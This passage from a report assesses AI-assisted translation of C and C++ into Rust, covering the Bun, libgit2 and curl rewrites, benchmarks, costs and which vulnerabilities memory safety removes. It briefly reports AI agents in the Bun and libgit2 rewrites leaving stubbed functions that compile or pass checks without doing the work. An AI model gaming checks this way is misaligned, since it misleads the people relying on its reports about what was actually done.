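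Rust first arrived in version 6.1, so three of the five cannot contain Rust code. The project copies fixes from newer kernels into the old ones and sometimes adds support for new hardware, but it does not aim to copy rewritten components. An operator that installs a system with kernel 6.12 today could therefore still be running an almost entirely C kernel in the mid-2030s.

Keeping those old kernels safe already takes a lot of work. According to LWN, the five-person kernel team reviews more than 1,000 patches a month, plus about 2,000 CVE entries for version 6.1 alone. An automated step discards entries for parts of the kernel that the project does not use, and people check the rest.

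Manufacturers of embedded devices are mostly still experimenting with Rust. In 2026, the consultancy Beningo Embedded Group advises clients to try Rust in pilot projects, and expects to recommend wider use in two or three years. It says a few experienced teams have shipped Rust firmware, including the chip maker Espressif and some companies in the car industry. But it adds that most embedded developers have not yet put Rust into a product. The quality of Rust's support libraries varies between chip families, and Rust programmers are harder to hire than C programmers.

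Electronic Design's *Rust in Safety-Critical Systems* describes a similar stage in products whose failure could injure people. Several organizations have shipped prototypes or less critical components in Rust, usually at the edges of the system, where code reads outside data or handles encryption. They have generally not moved the control logic to Rust. The article comes from AdaCore, which sells programming tools for these systems and therefore has an interest in describing the change as under way.

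Certification makes such companies cautious. VDC Strategy's *Memory-Safe Languages Offer Protection for Devices and TCO* (2026), which AdaCore also published, finds that more than 70% of engineering projects have safety-critical requirements. A manufacturer that rewrites a certified component may have to produce the safety evidence again, even when the old component works.

SecurityBrief UK points out that many embedded processors and operating systems lack support for memory-safe languages. The Linux kernel supports Rust on the most common types of processor, but its developers were unsure about some others. At the December 2025 meeting, Ojeda thought Rust should work on s390, the IBM mainframe design that many banks use, but did not know whether it did.

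### Observed rates

The rates below measure how much memory-safe code was added, most of which did not replace existing code. The Linux kernel comparison uses the 28.2 million memory-unsafe lines counted earlier, including headers. The Windows comparison assumes that Microsoft wrote the 188,000 lines over three years and that Windows has 50 million lines in total, which is a doubtful figure.

Google gives no total for the C and C++ in Android. As a rough comparison, 1.7 million lines a year is about 1.2% of the 140 million lines in the middle estimate for critical infrastructure. A separate effort as large as Android's, devoted entirely to replacing old code, would take about 80 years to replace those 140 million lines.

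| Software | Period | Memory-safe lines added per year | Share of existing unsafe code | Change in unsafe code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 2020–2025 | 0.8 million on average, perhaps 1.7 million recently | Unknown | Google's C++ still growing |
| Linux kernel | February–June 2026 | 48,000 | 0.17% | About 750,000 more lines of C a year, without headers |
| Windows | 2020–2023 | 63,000 | 0.13% | Unknown |
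| Industrial Linux kernels 4.4, 4.19 and 5.10 | To December 2025 | None | 0% | Mostly fixes to existing C |

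## Can AI translation make migration fast enough?

AI can now translate C into Rust faster than people can check the result. In 2026, programmers used it to rewrite projects of roughly 100,000 to 540,000 lines, and paid 2 to 31 cents a line for the models. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines by hand, or $1,000 a line. Wallach manages TRACTOR, a DARPA research programme on translating C to Rust automatically.

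Even after the new code is written, someone has to show that it behaves like the old program, and the makers of other products have to adopt it.

### Two translations of the same function

The C function `greet` copies a name into ten slots without checking that it fits. A literal Rust translation keeps the flaw:

```rust
unsafe fn greet(input: *const u8, length: usize) {
    let mut name = [0u8; 10];
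    let slots = name.as_mut_ptr();
    for i in 0..length {
        unsafe { *slots.add(i) = *input.add(i); }
    }
    /* ... use name ... */
}
```

Here `slots` and `input` are raw pointers, so the eleventh character still overwrites whatever comes next in memory. A better translation uses a type that carries the input's length with it:

```rust
fn greet(input: &[u8]) {
    let mut name = [0u8; 10];
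    for i in 0..input.len() {
        name[i] = input[i];
    }
    /* ... use name ... */
}
```

This version stops at the eleventh character. To write it, a translator has to work out that `length` gives the length of `input`, which isn't explicit in the C code. C2Rust, an older tool that follows fixed rules, keeps the raw pointers. Language models can often infer the connection from the names and from how other code calls the function.

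### From old code to a release

Intel has built a translation tool as part of TRACTOR. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, describe how they tried it on libgit2, a C library that implements the version-control system Git. A full translation goes through seven steps, and Intel's tool automates the first four:

1. Split the code into functions, data structures and global variables, and put each one after those it depends on. In libgit2 there were about 4,600 pieces, including 133 that depended on one another and had to go together.
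2. Have a language model translate one piece at a time. The model sees the related Rust that it has already written, plus examples of C code that uses the piece, because a C pointer doesn't always declare what it points to.
3. Compile the result. Intel's tool makes the compiler reject any unsafe Rust, and the model tries again after an error.
4. Run the project's old tests. A wrapper lets the remaining C code call the new Rust, so the tests can run on a half-translated program.
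5. Feed generated inputs to the old and new versions and look for differences, a technique called differential fuzzing.
6. Have people review the code, especially any unsafe blocks.
7. Release it and get other products to adopt it.

How engineers split the code affects which flaws the later steps can find. Runtime Verification, a software-checking company, rewrote a parser from the Linux kernel and compared the two versions by differential fuzzing. The flaw in the original was a mismatch between the code that counted items to allocate memory and the code that then read them in. The company had to keep both parts because the flaw could not occur in the reading code alone.

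Google used AI in 2026 to rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the rewrite as a way to reduce memory-safety vulnerabilities in libraries that other software depends on. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the team automated the migration and kept the library's speed, but found that AI translations still need human oversight. An image library suits this method because a fuzzer can easily check whether two versions produce the same picture.

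Arvinte and Cornelius skipped the tests in step 4 when translating libgit2, to see how hard the result would be to repair. The tool turned about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust with no unsafe blocks, at an average of 55 cents per piece, or roughly $2,500 in total. The program compiled, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately.

One cause was a comparison that checked whether two objects had the same address instead of the same contents. The model had also left several file operations as stubs, which compile but do nothing. A developer working with an AI assistant fixed these faults in eight hours, for another $6.50. The program then completed a benchmark script without crashing, and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own source code. These tests cover only a small part of what libgit2 does.

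### Bun

The best-known AI rewrite is of Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic bought in December 2025. Bun was written in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of fixing use-after-free bugs and memory leaks one at a time, so in May 2026 he used an unreleased Claude model to move the whole project to Rust in 11 days.

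*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives Bun's original size as 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. The Rust version had about 780,000 lines by July. The figure of a million lines that people often cite is the number of lines the change added.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Claude wrote the answers into a guide for the other agents. Under one rule, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, they were not to use raw pointers just to silence the compiler. After a trial on 3 of the 1,448 files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust and at least two others looked for mistakes.

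The first complete draft didn't compile. Reorganizing it exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents worked through one component at a time. Some agents replaced the failing functions with stubs, as had happened with libgit2, until Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds.

Then the agents fixed test failures until none remained. On Linux, Bun has 60,624 tests that make almost 1.4 million checks. The tests are in TypeScript, so the same ones could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, considers these shared tests crucial because they let the agents check most of their work without a person.

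Using the model would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

### What happened to Bun afterwards

Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June. Sumner says it started 10% faster on Linux, and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release.

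The rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that used to work, all of which the team has fixed. In one case, the code that added a file to a list was inside an assertion. The line looks almost identical in the two languages, but Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` skips that code in release builds. As a result, the feature worked in developers' builds but broke for some users.

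Another regression shows why the move to Rust was still useful. The agents had left a placeholder value in the code that stores filenames, which reduced how many it could hold. Large projects reached the new limit and triggered an old bug that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Rust's bounds check stopped the program before it could write past the end of an array. Before the move, Bun's Linux and macOS versions had run without that check.

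Willison reports that on 19 July the new version was still available only as a canary, an early release for people willing to test it. Liu (2026) argues that canary testing cannot replace human review, and that the risk of the rewrite falls on the engineers who run Bun and on their users. Sumner read much of the code but relied mainly on the tests and on checking that the reviewing agents were catching mistakes.

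Bun shows that one engineer can translate half a million lines in less than two weeks. Most old C projects would be harder to translate. Sumner had written Bun's first version alone and knew it well, and the team did not have to persuade anyone else to accept the change. Bun also had tests for almost everything. About a fifth of Bun was C++, and it still uses large C and C++ libraries, including a JavaScript engine and a database.

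AI can write some of the missing tests. Arvinte and Cornelius gave Claude Mythos Preview 68 small C libraries and asked it to write tests that run every branch, meaning each path the code can take at a decision. Its tests covered 88% of branches on average, for about $13 per library, and guided translation as well as expert-written tests did. But none of the projects had more than 3,500 lines, and doing the same for millions of lines remains unsolved.

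### TRACTOR's results

DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* program aims to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer's code. Six teams started work in June 2025. In 2026, Wallach thought it was too early to name a winner.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the teams' tools. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of small programs and three larger projects, the largest being a modified libgit2 with around 100,000 lines. A translation passes if it gives the same output as the C program on every test. The second set includes difficult features such as manually allocated memory, but not inline assembly or concurrent code, which are both common in operating-system kernels.

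The evaluators also had to decide what counts as correct when the C program is wrong. If `greet` receives eleven characters, the C standard allows anything to happen. A translator can reproduce the overflow, stop the program or shorten the name, but only reproducing the overflow preserves what the old program did. Okhravi and colleagues exclude such inputs from automatic scoring. They consider a silent change in behaviour the worst outcome, since other programs may depend on the old behaviour.

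An early evaluation gave only combined results for the six teams, according to *ORBIT* (2026), but outside researchers have used the same tests. Schesch and Ernst (2026), in *Agentic C to Rust translation*, built ACTOR, which lets an AI agent choose its own approach and then test its work against the C original. They compared it with other tools on 338 test cases. Of these, 128 are different configurations of a single digital-signature library, SPHINCS+, so it helps to look at the results without them:

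| Tool | Passed, of 338 | Passed without SPHINCS+, of 210 | Unsafe share of all Rust lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTOR | 325 | 197 | 50% |
| C2Rust | 204 | 204 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4, asked once | 154 | 154 | 10% |
| SmartC2Rust | 40 | 40 | 2% |

ACTOR's lead over C2Rust comes entirely from SPHINCS+. On the other cases, C2Rust, an older rule-based tool, passed slightly more tests, though its Rust was mostly unsafe. The tools that produced the safest code failed far more often.

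Some unsafe Rust is unavoidable here, because many of the tests require a library that existing C programs can call without changes. An unsafe wrapper around safe code would be enough. But a count of unsafe lines doesn't show how a program uses them. Okhravi and colleagues found that one team's tool had written a safe function and an unsafe wrapper that reimplemented the function instead of calling it.

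Intel's tool allows unsafe code only in the wrappers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its translations passed every test for 75 of the 80 projects in the second set. Each project has between 150 and 3,000 lines, far fewer than a browser.

### When the tests miss the fault

A translator can have a high pass rate and still produce many faulty translations. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, found 34 translators that use language models. For eleven of them, runnable copies of both the Rust and the original C were public. Hassnain ran both versions on new inputs, compared all the outputs, and ignored differences where the C program's behaviour was undefined.

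All eleven translators had released faulty translations. Hassnain counted 160 defects, 93 of which caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of those cases, the check had never compared the original and the translation on an input that revealed the fault.

Some of the mistakes are easy to see once someone tries the right input. One tool translated `tail`, which shows the end of a file. With the option `-c 3`, it should print the last three bytes, but the Rust version printed the last three lines. Another tool used a program that tries to prove two versions are equivalent. Its records listed 90 successful proofs, but none had reached the step that compared the versions.

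Hassnain tested 149 translations by ACTOR and found faults in 36, including 26 that ACTOR had counted as correct. About half of the defects involved reading numbers. For example, C's usual functions accept a number with a space in front, while the Rust function that ACTOR used rejects it. This difference wouldn't let an attacker take over a machine, but it could break a product that has sent numbers in that form for twenty years.

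Several of these translators date from 2024 and used older models, so newer ones may do better. But Hassnain's tests also missed bugs, catching between 20% and 91% of those Hassnain planted in the code, depending on the translator. More varied inputs would find more bugs, and AI can generate them easily.

Human translators make mistakes too. Schesch and Ernst found errors in 13 of 100 test suites that people had adapted from C to Rust for another benchmark. But *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) found that none of the three automated translators it evaluated consistently matched human work on all its quality measures.

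### A dollar a line and a million lines a month

The Great Refactor, IFP's plan to translate 100 million lines before 2030, would cost $100 million. At a dollar a line, a billion lines would cost $1 billion. An organization translating 100 million lines every five years would need 50 years to translate that many.

In a job advertisement, Galen Hunt of Microsoft proposed a much faster pace with the slogan "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". At that rate, a billion lines would take one engineer 1,000 months, or a team of 21 four years. Hunt later added a correction saying that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust with AI.

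Recent projects have been cheaper per line than IFP's budget, but their reported costs leave out most of the human work. *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one in which outsiders used AI agents to turn curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. The work took a little over three weeks, and they put the cost at $8,600.

| Project | Cost per original line | Cost of a billion lines at that price | What the price covers |
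|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by hand | $1,000 | $1 trillion | An industry estimate |
| The Great Refactor | $1 | $1 billion | Staff, computing and help with adoption |
| Bun | 31 cents | $310 million | Model use until all tests passed |
| curl | 5 cents | $46 million | The rewriters' stated spending |
| libgit2 | 2 cents | $23 million | Model use for a first version that crashed |

During the 11 days of the rewrite, Sumner worked at a rate of about 1.5 million lines a month, faster than Hunt's target. But the new Bun had no general release by 19 July, 77 days after the start. Measured over all 77 days, the rate is about 210,000 lines a month.

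The Great Refactor would now have to translate about 2.7 million lines a month, or five projects the size of Bun, to reach its target of 100 million lines by the end of 2029. Bun, curl and libgit2 together had about 830,000 lines, less than 1% of that target.

In its proposal, IFP asks for funding and suggests that the US government pay $50–75 million of the total. DARPA has already committed money to translation research through its TRACTOR program. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports a $5 million TRACTOR award to a team from four universities. TRACTOR develops translation tools, while IFP wants to apply them to particular libraries and get people to use the translated versions.

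### Would it save $2 billion?

IFP estimates that translating 100 million lines would save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited one costs $4.8 million, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. The number of flaws follows from these figures:

saving per flaw = 0.5% × $4.8 million + $3,000 = $27,000

$2 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 74,000 memory-safety flaws

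That is about 740 memory-safety flaws per million lines. IFP also assumes that 70% of vulnerabilities involve memory safety, so the total would be about 106,000, or roughly one per thousand lines.

This density is high but possible. OpenAI's agents found 948 exploitable flaws in roughly 3 million lines of the Linux kernel, or about 320 per million lines. They had chosen code likely to contain flaws, but they probably also missed some. The exploitation rate also looks reasonable, since VulnCheck saw attacks on two of the 442 CVEs it traced to Anthropic, or 0.45%.

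Almost 90% of the saving comes from preventing about 370 costly incidents. An average cost of $4.8 million may be too low for a flaw in a widely used library, where one flaw can lead to thousands of incidents, and too high for a flaw in a small library that few important systems use.

Even if IFP has greatly overestimated the number of flaws, the project could be worth its cost:

$100 million ÷ $27,000 ≈ 3,700 flaws, or 37 per million lines

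This assumes that everyone adopts the translated code. If adoption prevented only a tenth of the losses, the original code would need to contain 370 memory-safety flaws per million lines for the project to break even.

### Who will read all the new code?

IFP expects human review to become the main bottleneck. Suppose an engineer can carefully review 1,000 lines of translated code a day, which is a generous guess, and works 220 days a year. If the Rust is no longer than the C, reviewing all of it would take:

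| Code to review | Work needed |
|---|---|
| 10 million lines (the low estimate of what needs to move) | 45 engineer-years |
| 100 million lines (the Great Refactor) | 455 engineer-years |
| 140 million lines (the middle estimate) | 636 engineer-years |
| 1 billion lines | 4,545 engineer-years |

IFP would spend about 70% of its budget, or $70 million, on expert staff. If each person costs $200,000 a year, which is again a guess, that pays for 350 person-years. That is not enough to read 100 million lines, even if the staff did nothing else. An engineer working at Hunt's pace would have to read about 100 lines a minute all day. Both plans therefore depend on automated checks for most of the code, with people reading only the riskiest parts.

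Wallach thinks it is harder to produce evidence that two programs are equivalent than to translate one into the other. Old projects often lack good tests, and the code may be their only specification. Optimists can point out that AI is getting better at producing this evidence, and IFP argues that checking a translation is easier for AI than writing one. But AI checks have weaknesses, and the stubs in Bun and libgit2 show that a model can pass a check without doing the work.

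### Maintainers and moving targets

A rewrite starts to fall behind the original as soon as it begins. While agents were translating curl, its developers made over 300 changes, including about 200 bug fixes and several fixes for vulnerabilities. Stenberg doesn't believe in rewrites and argues that curl's value comes from decades of feedback and its community of developers. The rewriters had not contacted the project.

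AI could translate each new fix as it appears. Stenberg acknowledges this, noting that curl makes only about 11 changes a day. Someone would still have to check the translations, handle vulnerability reports for the Rust version and persuade users that it will be around in ten years. A rewrite done without the original maintainers creates a second project and leaves the first one in use.

Translating in small steps can avoid some of this trouble. *A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust* reports that the programming language's runtime worked at every stage and ended up about as fast as before. Maintainers can also accept a gradual translation one part at a time and keep fixing bugs in the meantime. But Sumner chose to replace everything at once because gradual rewrites need temporary code to connect the two languages.

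Maintainers also have to understand the code they accept. IFP lists a shortage of Rust skills among the main obstacles, since a volunteer who has written C for twenty years may not be able to review thousands of lines of Rust. Sumner tried to solve this by keeping the new code close to the old, so that anyone who knew the Zig version could follow it. This left more unsafe code, about 27,000 lines, which the team plans to reduce over time.

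IFP wants to start with libraries that are widely used, short of maintainers and well tested. Projects with few maintainers would probably welcome help more than curl does, but they are less likely to have good tests.

### Getting other products to switch

A translated library can replace the C version quickly only if existing programs can use it without changes. Schesch and Ernst found that C2SaferRust, another AI translator, often made functions safer by changing the form of their inputs, so C programs could no longer call them. The developers of every dependent product then have to change their own code.

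Arvinte and Cornelius note that firmware is even harder because it often relies on assembly or direct control of hardware, which safe Rust doesn't allow. Joel Marcey of the Rust Foundation told ReversingLabs that neither Windows nor Linux was likely to become all Rust in the foreseeable future, because they contain old code and depend on particular hardware. He expects Rust to spread through new components instead.

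The easiest targets for translation are libraries like giflib, which have a narrow job and read untrusted files. Reviewing all 3.3 million lines of the sixteen exposed projects counted earlier would take about 15 engineer-years at 1,000 lines a day. A company that ships such a library in its own products can switch as soon as it trusts the new version. Hospitals and utilities would still have to wait for the same manufacturers and maintenance windows that delay patches.

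## How much of the danger would memory-safe code remove?

About four fifths of the published flaws that Anthropic's models have found in C and C++ code are memory errors. Rust would have prevented nearly all of these or turned them into crashes. The remaining fifth includes some of the most severe flaws. Attackers are known to have used two flaws whose discovery is credited to Anthropic, and memory safety would not have stopped either one.

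### 95 published flaws

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard listed 95 public CVEs, with a label for each type of flaw. Grouping the labels gives these totals:

| Type of flaw | All CVEs | In C or C++ code |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds write | 45 | 44 |
| Use-after-free | 15 | 14 |
| Out-of-bounds read | 5 | 5 |
| Possible memory error | 3 | 3 |
| Forged signature, unchecked certificate or weak encryption | 9 | 8 |
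| Injected command, query or script | 6 | 1 |
| Bypassed login or permission | 5 | 1 |
| Escape from a limit on files, network addresses or templates | 5 | 0 |
| Endless loop or runaway recursion | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 95 | 78 |

Two of the three possible memory errors are arithmetic mistakes in the antivirus scanner ClamAV that may lead to bad memory accesses. The third is a LibreOffice overflow that Anthropic labels "other".

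Clear memory errors account for 65 of the 95 CVEs, or 68%. Fifteen of the 95 are in programs written mainly in languages that are already memory-safe, such as JavaScript, PHP and Go, and another two are in Rust code. A migration would change only the C and C++ code, where clear memory errors account for 63 of 78 CVEs, or 81%. Including three possible memory errors raises that to 85%. Four of the memory errors have two CVEs each, but counting each error once barely changes the result.

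The share is lower among the most dangerous flaws. Of the 41 CVEs in C and C++ rated high or critical, 29 (71%) are clear memory errors. That is close to Microsoft's figure of 70%, although Microsoft counted flaws of every severity.

Preventing a memory error can also mean turning it into a crash. Of the 63 memory errors in C and C++, 49 are out-of-bounds reads or writes. A Rust version with the same faulty logic would usually stop at a bounds check, but an attacker might still be able to crash it repeatedly.

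### Why 81% is probably too high

The 95 CVEs are a non-random sample of the flaws AI can find. Anthropic chooses which projects to scan and gives priority to serious flaws, and each project decides whether to publish an advisory. The 95 cover fewer than half of the 230 CVEs in Anthropic's records and about 2% of its reports to maintainers.

The encryption library wolfSSL, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP and LibreOffice account for 37 of the 95 CVEs. Memory errors make up 11 of LibreOffice's 12, and the twelfth is the overflow labelled "other". In wolfSSL, memory errors make up 6 of 13. If Anthropic had scanned more encryption libraries and fewer document readers, the overall share of memory errors would probably have been lower.

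The search method also favours memory errors. Anthropic focused on them in one search because crashes make them easier to confirm than logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own rules without misusing memory.

AI is getting better at finding logic bugs too. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test on 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed. Each model received the source code from before the fix and had to produce an input that made it behave differently from the fixed version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Opus 4.5 found five, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. When the researchers told Mythos 5 which rule the code was supposed to follow, it found 20 by reviewing the code and all 21 by trying to prove the code correct.

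The bugs were already public, so some may have been in the models' training data. Even so, the results suggest that logic bugs will make up a growing share of what AI finds. Eight of the 21 were in image-png, a Rust library.

### What would remain in wolfSSL

All six wolfSSL memory errors are rated low or medium. The other seven CVEs are cryptographic failures, and six of those are rated high or critical. A perfect Rust translation that kept the same logic would therefore have removed none of the high or critical flaws.

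The critical flaw let an attacker forge certificates for any website or server. A certificate is a signed statement that a server is what it claims to be, so a program using the faulty library could have trusted an impostor. Another flaw let an attacker forge a different kind of signature by setting both of its numbers to zero.

In two more cases, wolfSSL failed to check an authentication tag properly. The sender of an encrypted message computes this tag with a secret key, and the receiver recomputes it to confirm that nobody has altered the message. One wolfSSL function never checked the tag, and another accepted a shortened one, which is easier to guess. The Rust compiler cannot detect that a program lacks such a check.

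A Rust program can also have dangerous flaws that aren't memory errors. Anthropic's separate list of GitHub advisories includes a high-severity flaw in gitoxide, a Rust version of Git. The flaw let a malicious code repository run commands on the computer of anyone who updated one of its submodules.

### Which flaws have attackers used?

The two exploited flaws on VulnCheck's longer list of Anthropic-credited CVEs are CVE-2026-26980 and CVE-2026-61500. Only the former is among the 95 counted above.

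CVE-2026-26980 is an SQL injection flaw in Ghost, a publishing system written in JavaScript. In an SQL injection, a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, so the visitor can add their own instructions. The flaw let anyone read a Ghost site's database without logging in.

Horizon3, a security company, used Mythos to find CVE-2026-61500, a flaw in Rejetto HFS, a program for sharing files over the web. Intruder's *CVE-2026-61500* (2026) describes an attack that begins with the predictable random-number generator HFS used to make the secret key that signs login cookies. HFS also sent other numbers from that generator to anyone who tried to log in. An attacker could use a few of these numbers to work out the key, forge an administrator's cookie and then run code through a settings page.

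Neither flaw was a memory error, and both programs already use a memory-safe language. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but other evidence also shows attackers exploiting flaws that aren't memory errors. *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (Ullrich, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting an SQL injection flaw in WordPress in July 2026, shortly after its announcement. SecPod, a security company, reviewed the 75 flaws that CISA added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities between April and June, and named authentication failures, uncontrolled file manipulation and injected commands as recurring causes of full system compromise.

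Attackers also still use memory errors. Node2Shell was an out-of-bounds write, and memory errors made up 67% of the zero-days in Google's 2021 count. The benefit of migration therefore depends on the system, and is greater for a browser or phone than for a website whose own code is in PHP.

### Android's 1,000 flaws against 0.2

Vander Stoep puts the historical density of memory-safety flaws in Android's C and C++ at about 1,000 per million lines. For Rust the figure is 0.2, which comes from a single flaw:

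1 flaw ÷ 5 million lines = 0.2 per million lines

The flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library for decoding images. Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator would also have made the flaw impossible to exploit, because the allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages that crash the program when it touches them.

One flaw is too few to estimate the true rate precisely. If flaws turn up at random, finding one in 5 million lines is consistent with a density as high as 1.1 per million lines, the upper end of a 95% interval. That would still be about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

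A bigger problem is that people have had decades to search the C and C++, while most of Android's Rust dates from 2023 or later. Suppose the Rust is 1.5 years old on average. Using the average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years from Google's earlier simulation, the share of its flaws found so far would be:

1 − e^(−1.5 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 45%

Correcting for this roughly doubles the Rust density, to 0.4. Flaws in Rust may be harder to find than that model assumes, but they would have to be much harder to find to change the conclusion. Google has found one memory-safety flaw in Android's Rust code, which would need to contain about 50 for its density to be only 100 times lower than that of C and C++.

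Another estimate does not depend on that count. About 4% of Android's Rust is in unsafe blocks. If each of those lines were as likely to contain a memory error as a line of C, and the rest had none, the density would be:

4% × 1,000 = 40 per million lines

Rust would remove 96% of memory errors even if its unsafe code were as error-prone as C or C++. Based on its data, Google says this assumption greatly overstates the risk, perhaps because developers review unsafe code more carefully and the compiler still applies most of its checks there.

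The 96% figure applies to code with as little unsafe Rust as Android's. Bun's rewrite has a similar share, with about 27,000 of its 780,000 lines (3.5%) unsafe. But half of the Rust that ACTOR produced in its benchmark tests was unsafe. Under the same pessimistic assumption, such translations would remove only 50% of memory errors.

### Memory errors in Rust programs

The most worrying Rust entry on Anthropic's list is in Firecracker, which runs virtual machines. Cloud companies use virtual machines to keep customers' programs apart on a shared computer. A virtual machine could change the size of a message queue after the host had started using it, which could make the host access memory out of bounds. Anthropic lists the flaw as high severity. Such errors are rare in Rust, but this one could be serious because it crosses the boundary between a virtual machine and its host, which Firecracker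 exists to protect.

Suricata, which watches network traffic for attacks, has a high-severity use-after-free at line 547 of a Rust file, `mod.rs`. But Suricata mixes Rust with C, and a mistake in C code can crash the Rust code it calls. Programs that move to Rust one part at a time will have many boundaries between the two languages.

Microsoft's FORGE Lab found several memory errors in Rust's standard library, which nearly every Rust program uses. The lab searched with Hyenas, a research version of Microsoft's MDASH system. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, says that in some cases a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger the error, because the library relies on unsafe code internally. The errors came from three kinds of misplaced trust:

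- Some library code trusted other code not to panic, Rust's term for stopping with an error. A panic at the wrong moment can leave data half updated.
- Some trusted code supplied by the library's user. A sorting routine, for instance, might rely on the user's comparison function to give consistent answers.
- Some trusted the operating system to behave as expected.

An attacker who can only send data to a program usually cannot choose how the program calls the standard library. To exploit an error of the first two kinds, the attacker would have to find a program that already contains the unusual code that triggers it. These findings are therefore less urgent than the Firecracker flaw, although one error in the standard library can affect many programs. Bae still concludes that Rust's high standard is worth keeping.

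That standard also makes comparisons of CVE counts misleading. *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (Kobzol, 2026) points out that Rust and C projects treat potential memory errors differently. The C function `greet` could be acceptable in a library whose manual says that names must have at most ten characters. A safe Rust function that overflowed on an eleventh character would count as faulty even if no program ever passed it a name that long. Some Rust CVEs therefore describe flaws that no real program exposes.

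Rust's compiler can have bugs too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes research in which Claude looked for them. Faisal's *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026) reports that Claude tried to prove that safe Rust follows its own rules and found several dozen cases where it does not.

One was a five-line program that reads freed memory without any unsafe code. The program takes a reference to an item in a two-dimensional array. While working out the item's position, it gives away and frees the inner array that holds the item. The compiler fails to connect the two steps, so the reference ends up pointing at freed memory. This compiler bug dates from April 2019, and Rust's developers had not fixed it as of 3 December 2026.

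Anthropic does not consider these compiler bugs security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. A web server is at risk only if its own source code contains the strange pattern. But someone could use the pattern to hide a memory error in code that reviewers assume is safe. In October, a user named jsnell reported a different compiler bug with a similar effect (*struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment*). The bug is 11 years old, and the Rust project says that exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code (Owen, 2026, *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*).

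A related problem in the Linux kernel could be more dangerous. Users can load small programs into the kernel after a component called the eBPF verifier checks that they are safe. Faisal reports that Claude found more than 100 bugs in the verifier's logic. A program that the verifier wrongly approves may be able to corrupt the kernel's memory. Rewriting the verifier in Rust would not help if the new version had the same logic errors.

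### Do rarer flaws make attacks harder?

To take over a machine through a browser, an attacker might need one flaw to run code inside the browser, another to escape its restrictions and a third to take control of the operating system. Vander Stoep argues that each of these defenses becomes more effective as memory errors become rarer, because attackers have fewer flaws to combine.

Suppose each of three layers has ten usable flaws, any of which can be combined with any flaw in the other layers. Removing 70% of them leaves three in each layer:

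Before: 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 chains

After: 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 chains

Removing 70% of the flaws removes 97% of the chains, but the attacker still needs only one chain, and AI makes it easier to search for one. The largest gain comes when a layer has no usable flaws left, because then no chain works. The argument is also weaker for flaws that work on their own, such as the SQL injection that was all an attacker needed to read Ghost's database.

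Critics of migration can reply that attackers will turn to other types of flaw. Drescher (2026), in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs*, describes security researchers turning their attention to logic bugs as memory-safe languages spread. The newest Claude models can find many more logic bugs than older models could. Attackers have less reason to depend on memory errors if they can find a logic bug, such as a skipped login check, just as easily.

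Android's total number of reported flaws roughly halved between 2019 and 2024 even though flaws other than memory errors increased, which suggests that these only partly replace the missing memory errors. The counts don't show whether attackers changed their methods. Memory errors are also unusually useful to attackers because a memory error in almost any kind of program can let an attacker run any code. Many logic bugs let an attacker do only what the faulty feature can do, although the HFS flaw shows that this can include running code.

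The benefit of migration depends as much on how many blocked attackers find another way in as on the share of flaws removed. If migration removes 70% of flaws but half of the attackers it blocks find another way in, it prevents only 35% of attacks. The figure of one half is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real one.

### The share of flaws removed

The share of flaws that a rewrite in Rust removes equals the share that are memory errors times the fraction of those that Rust prevents. The estimates below apply only to C and C++ code that has been replaced, and they count a flaw as removed if it can still crash the program but do nothing worse.

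| Estimate | Memory errors among flaws | Prevented by Rust | Flaws removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50%, Microsoft's more recent share | 96% | 48% |
| Middle | 71%, high and critical CVEs on Anthropic's list | 96% | 68% |
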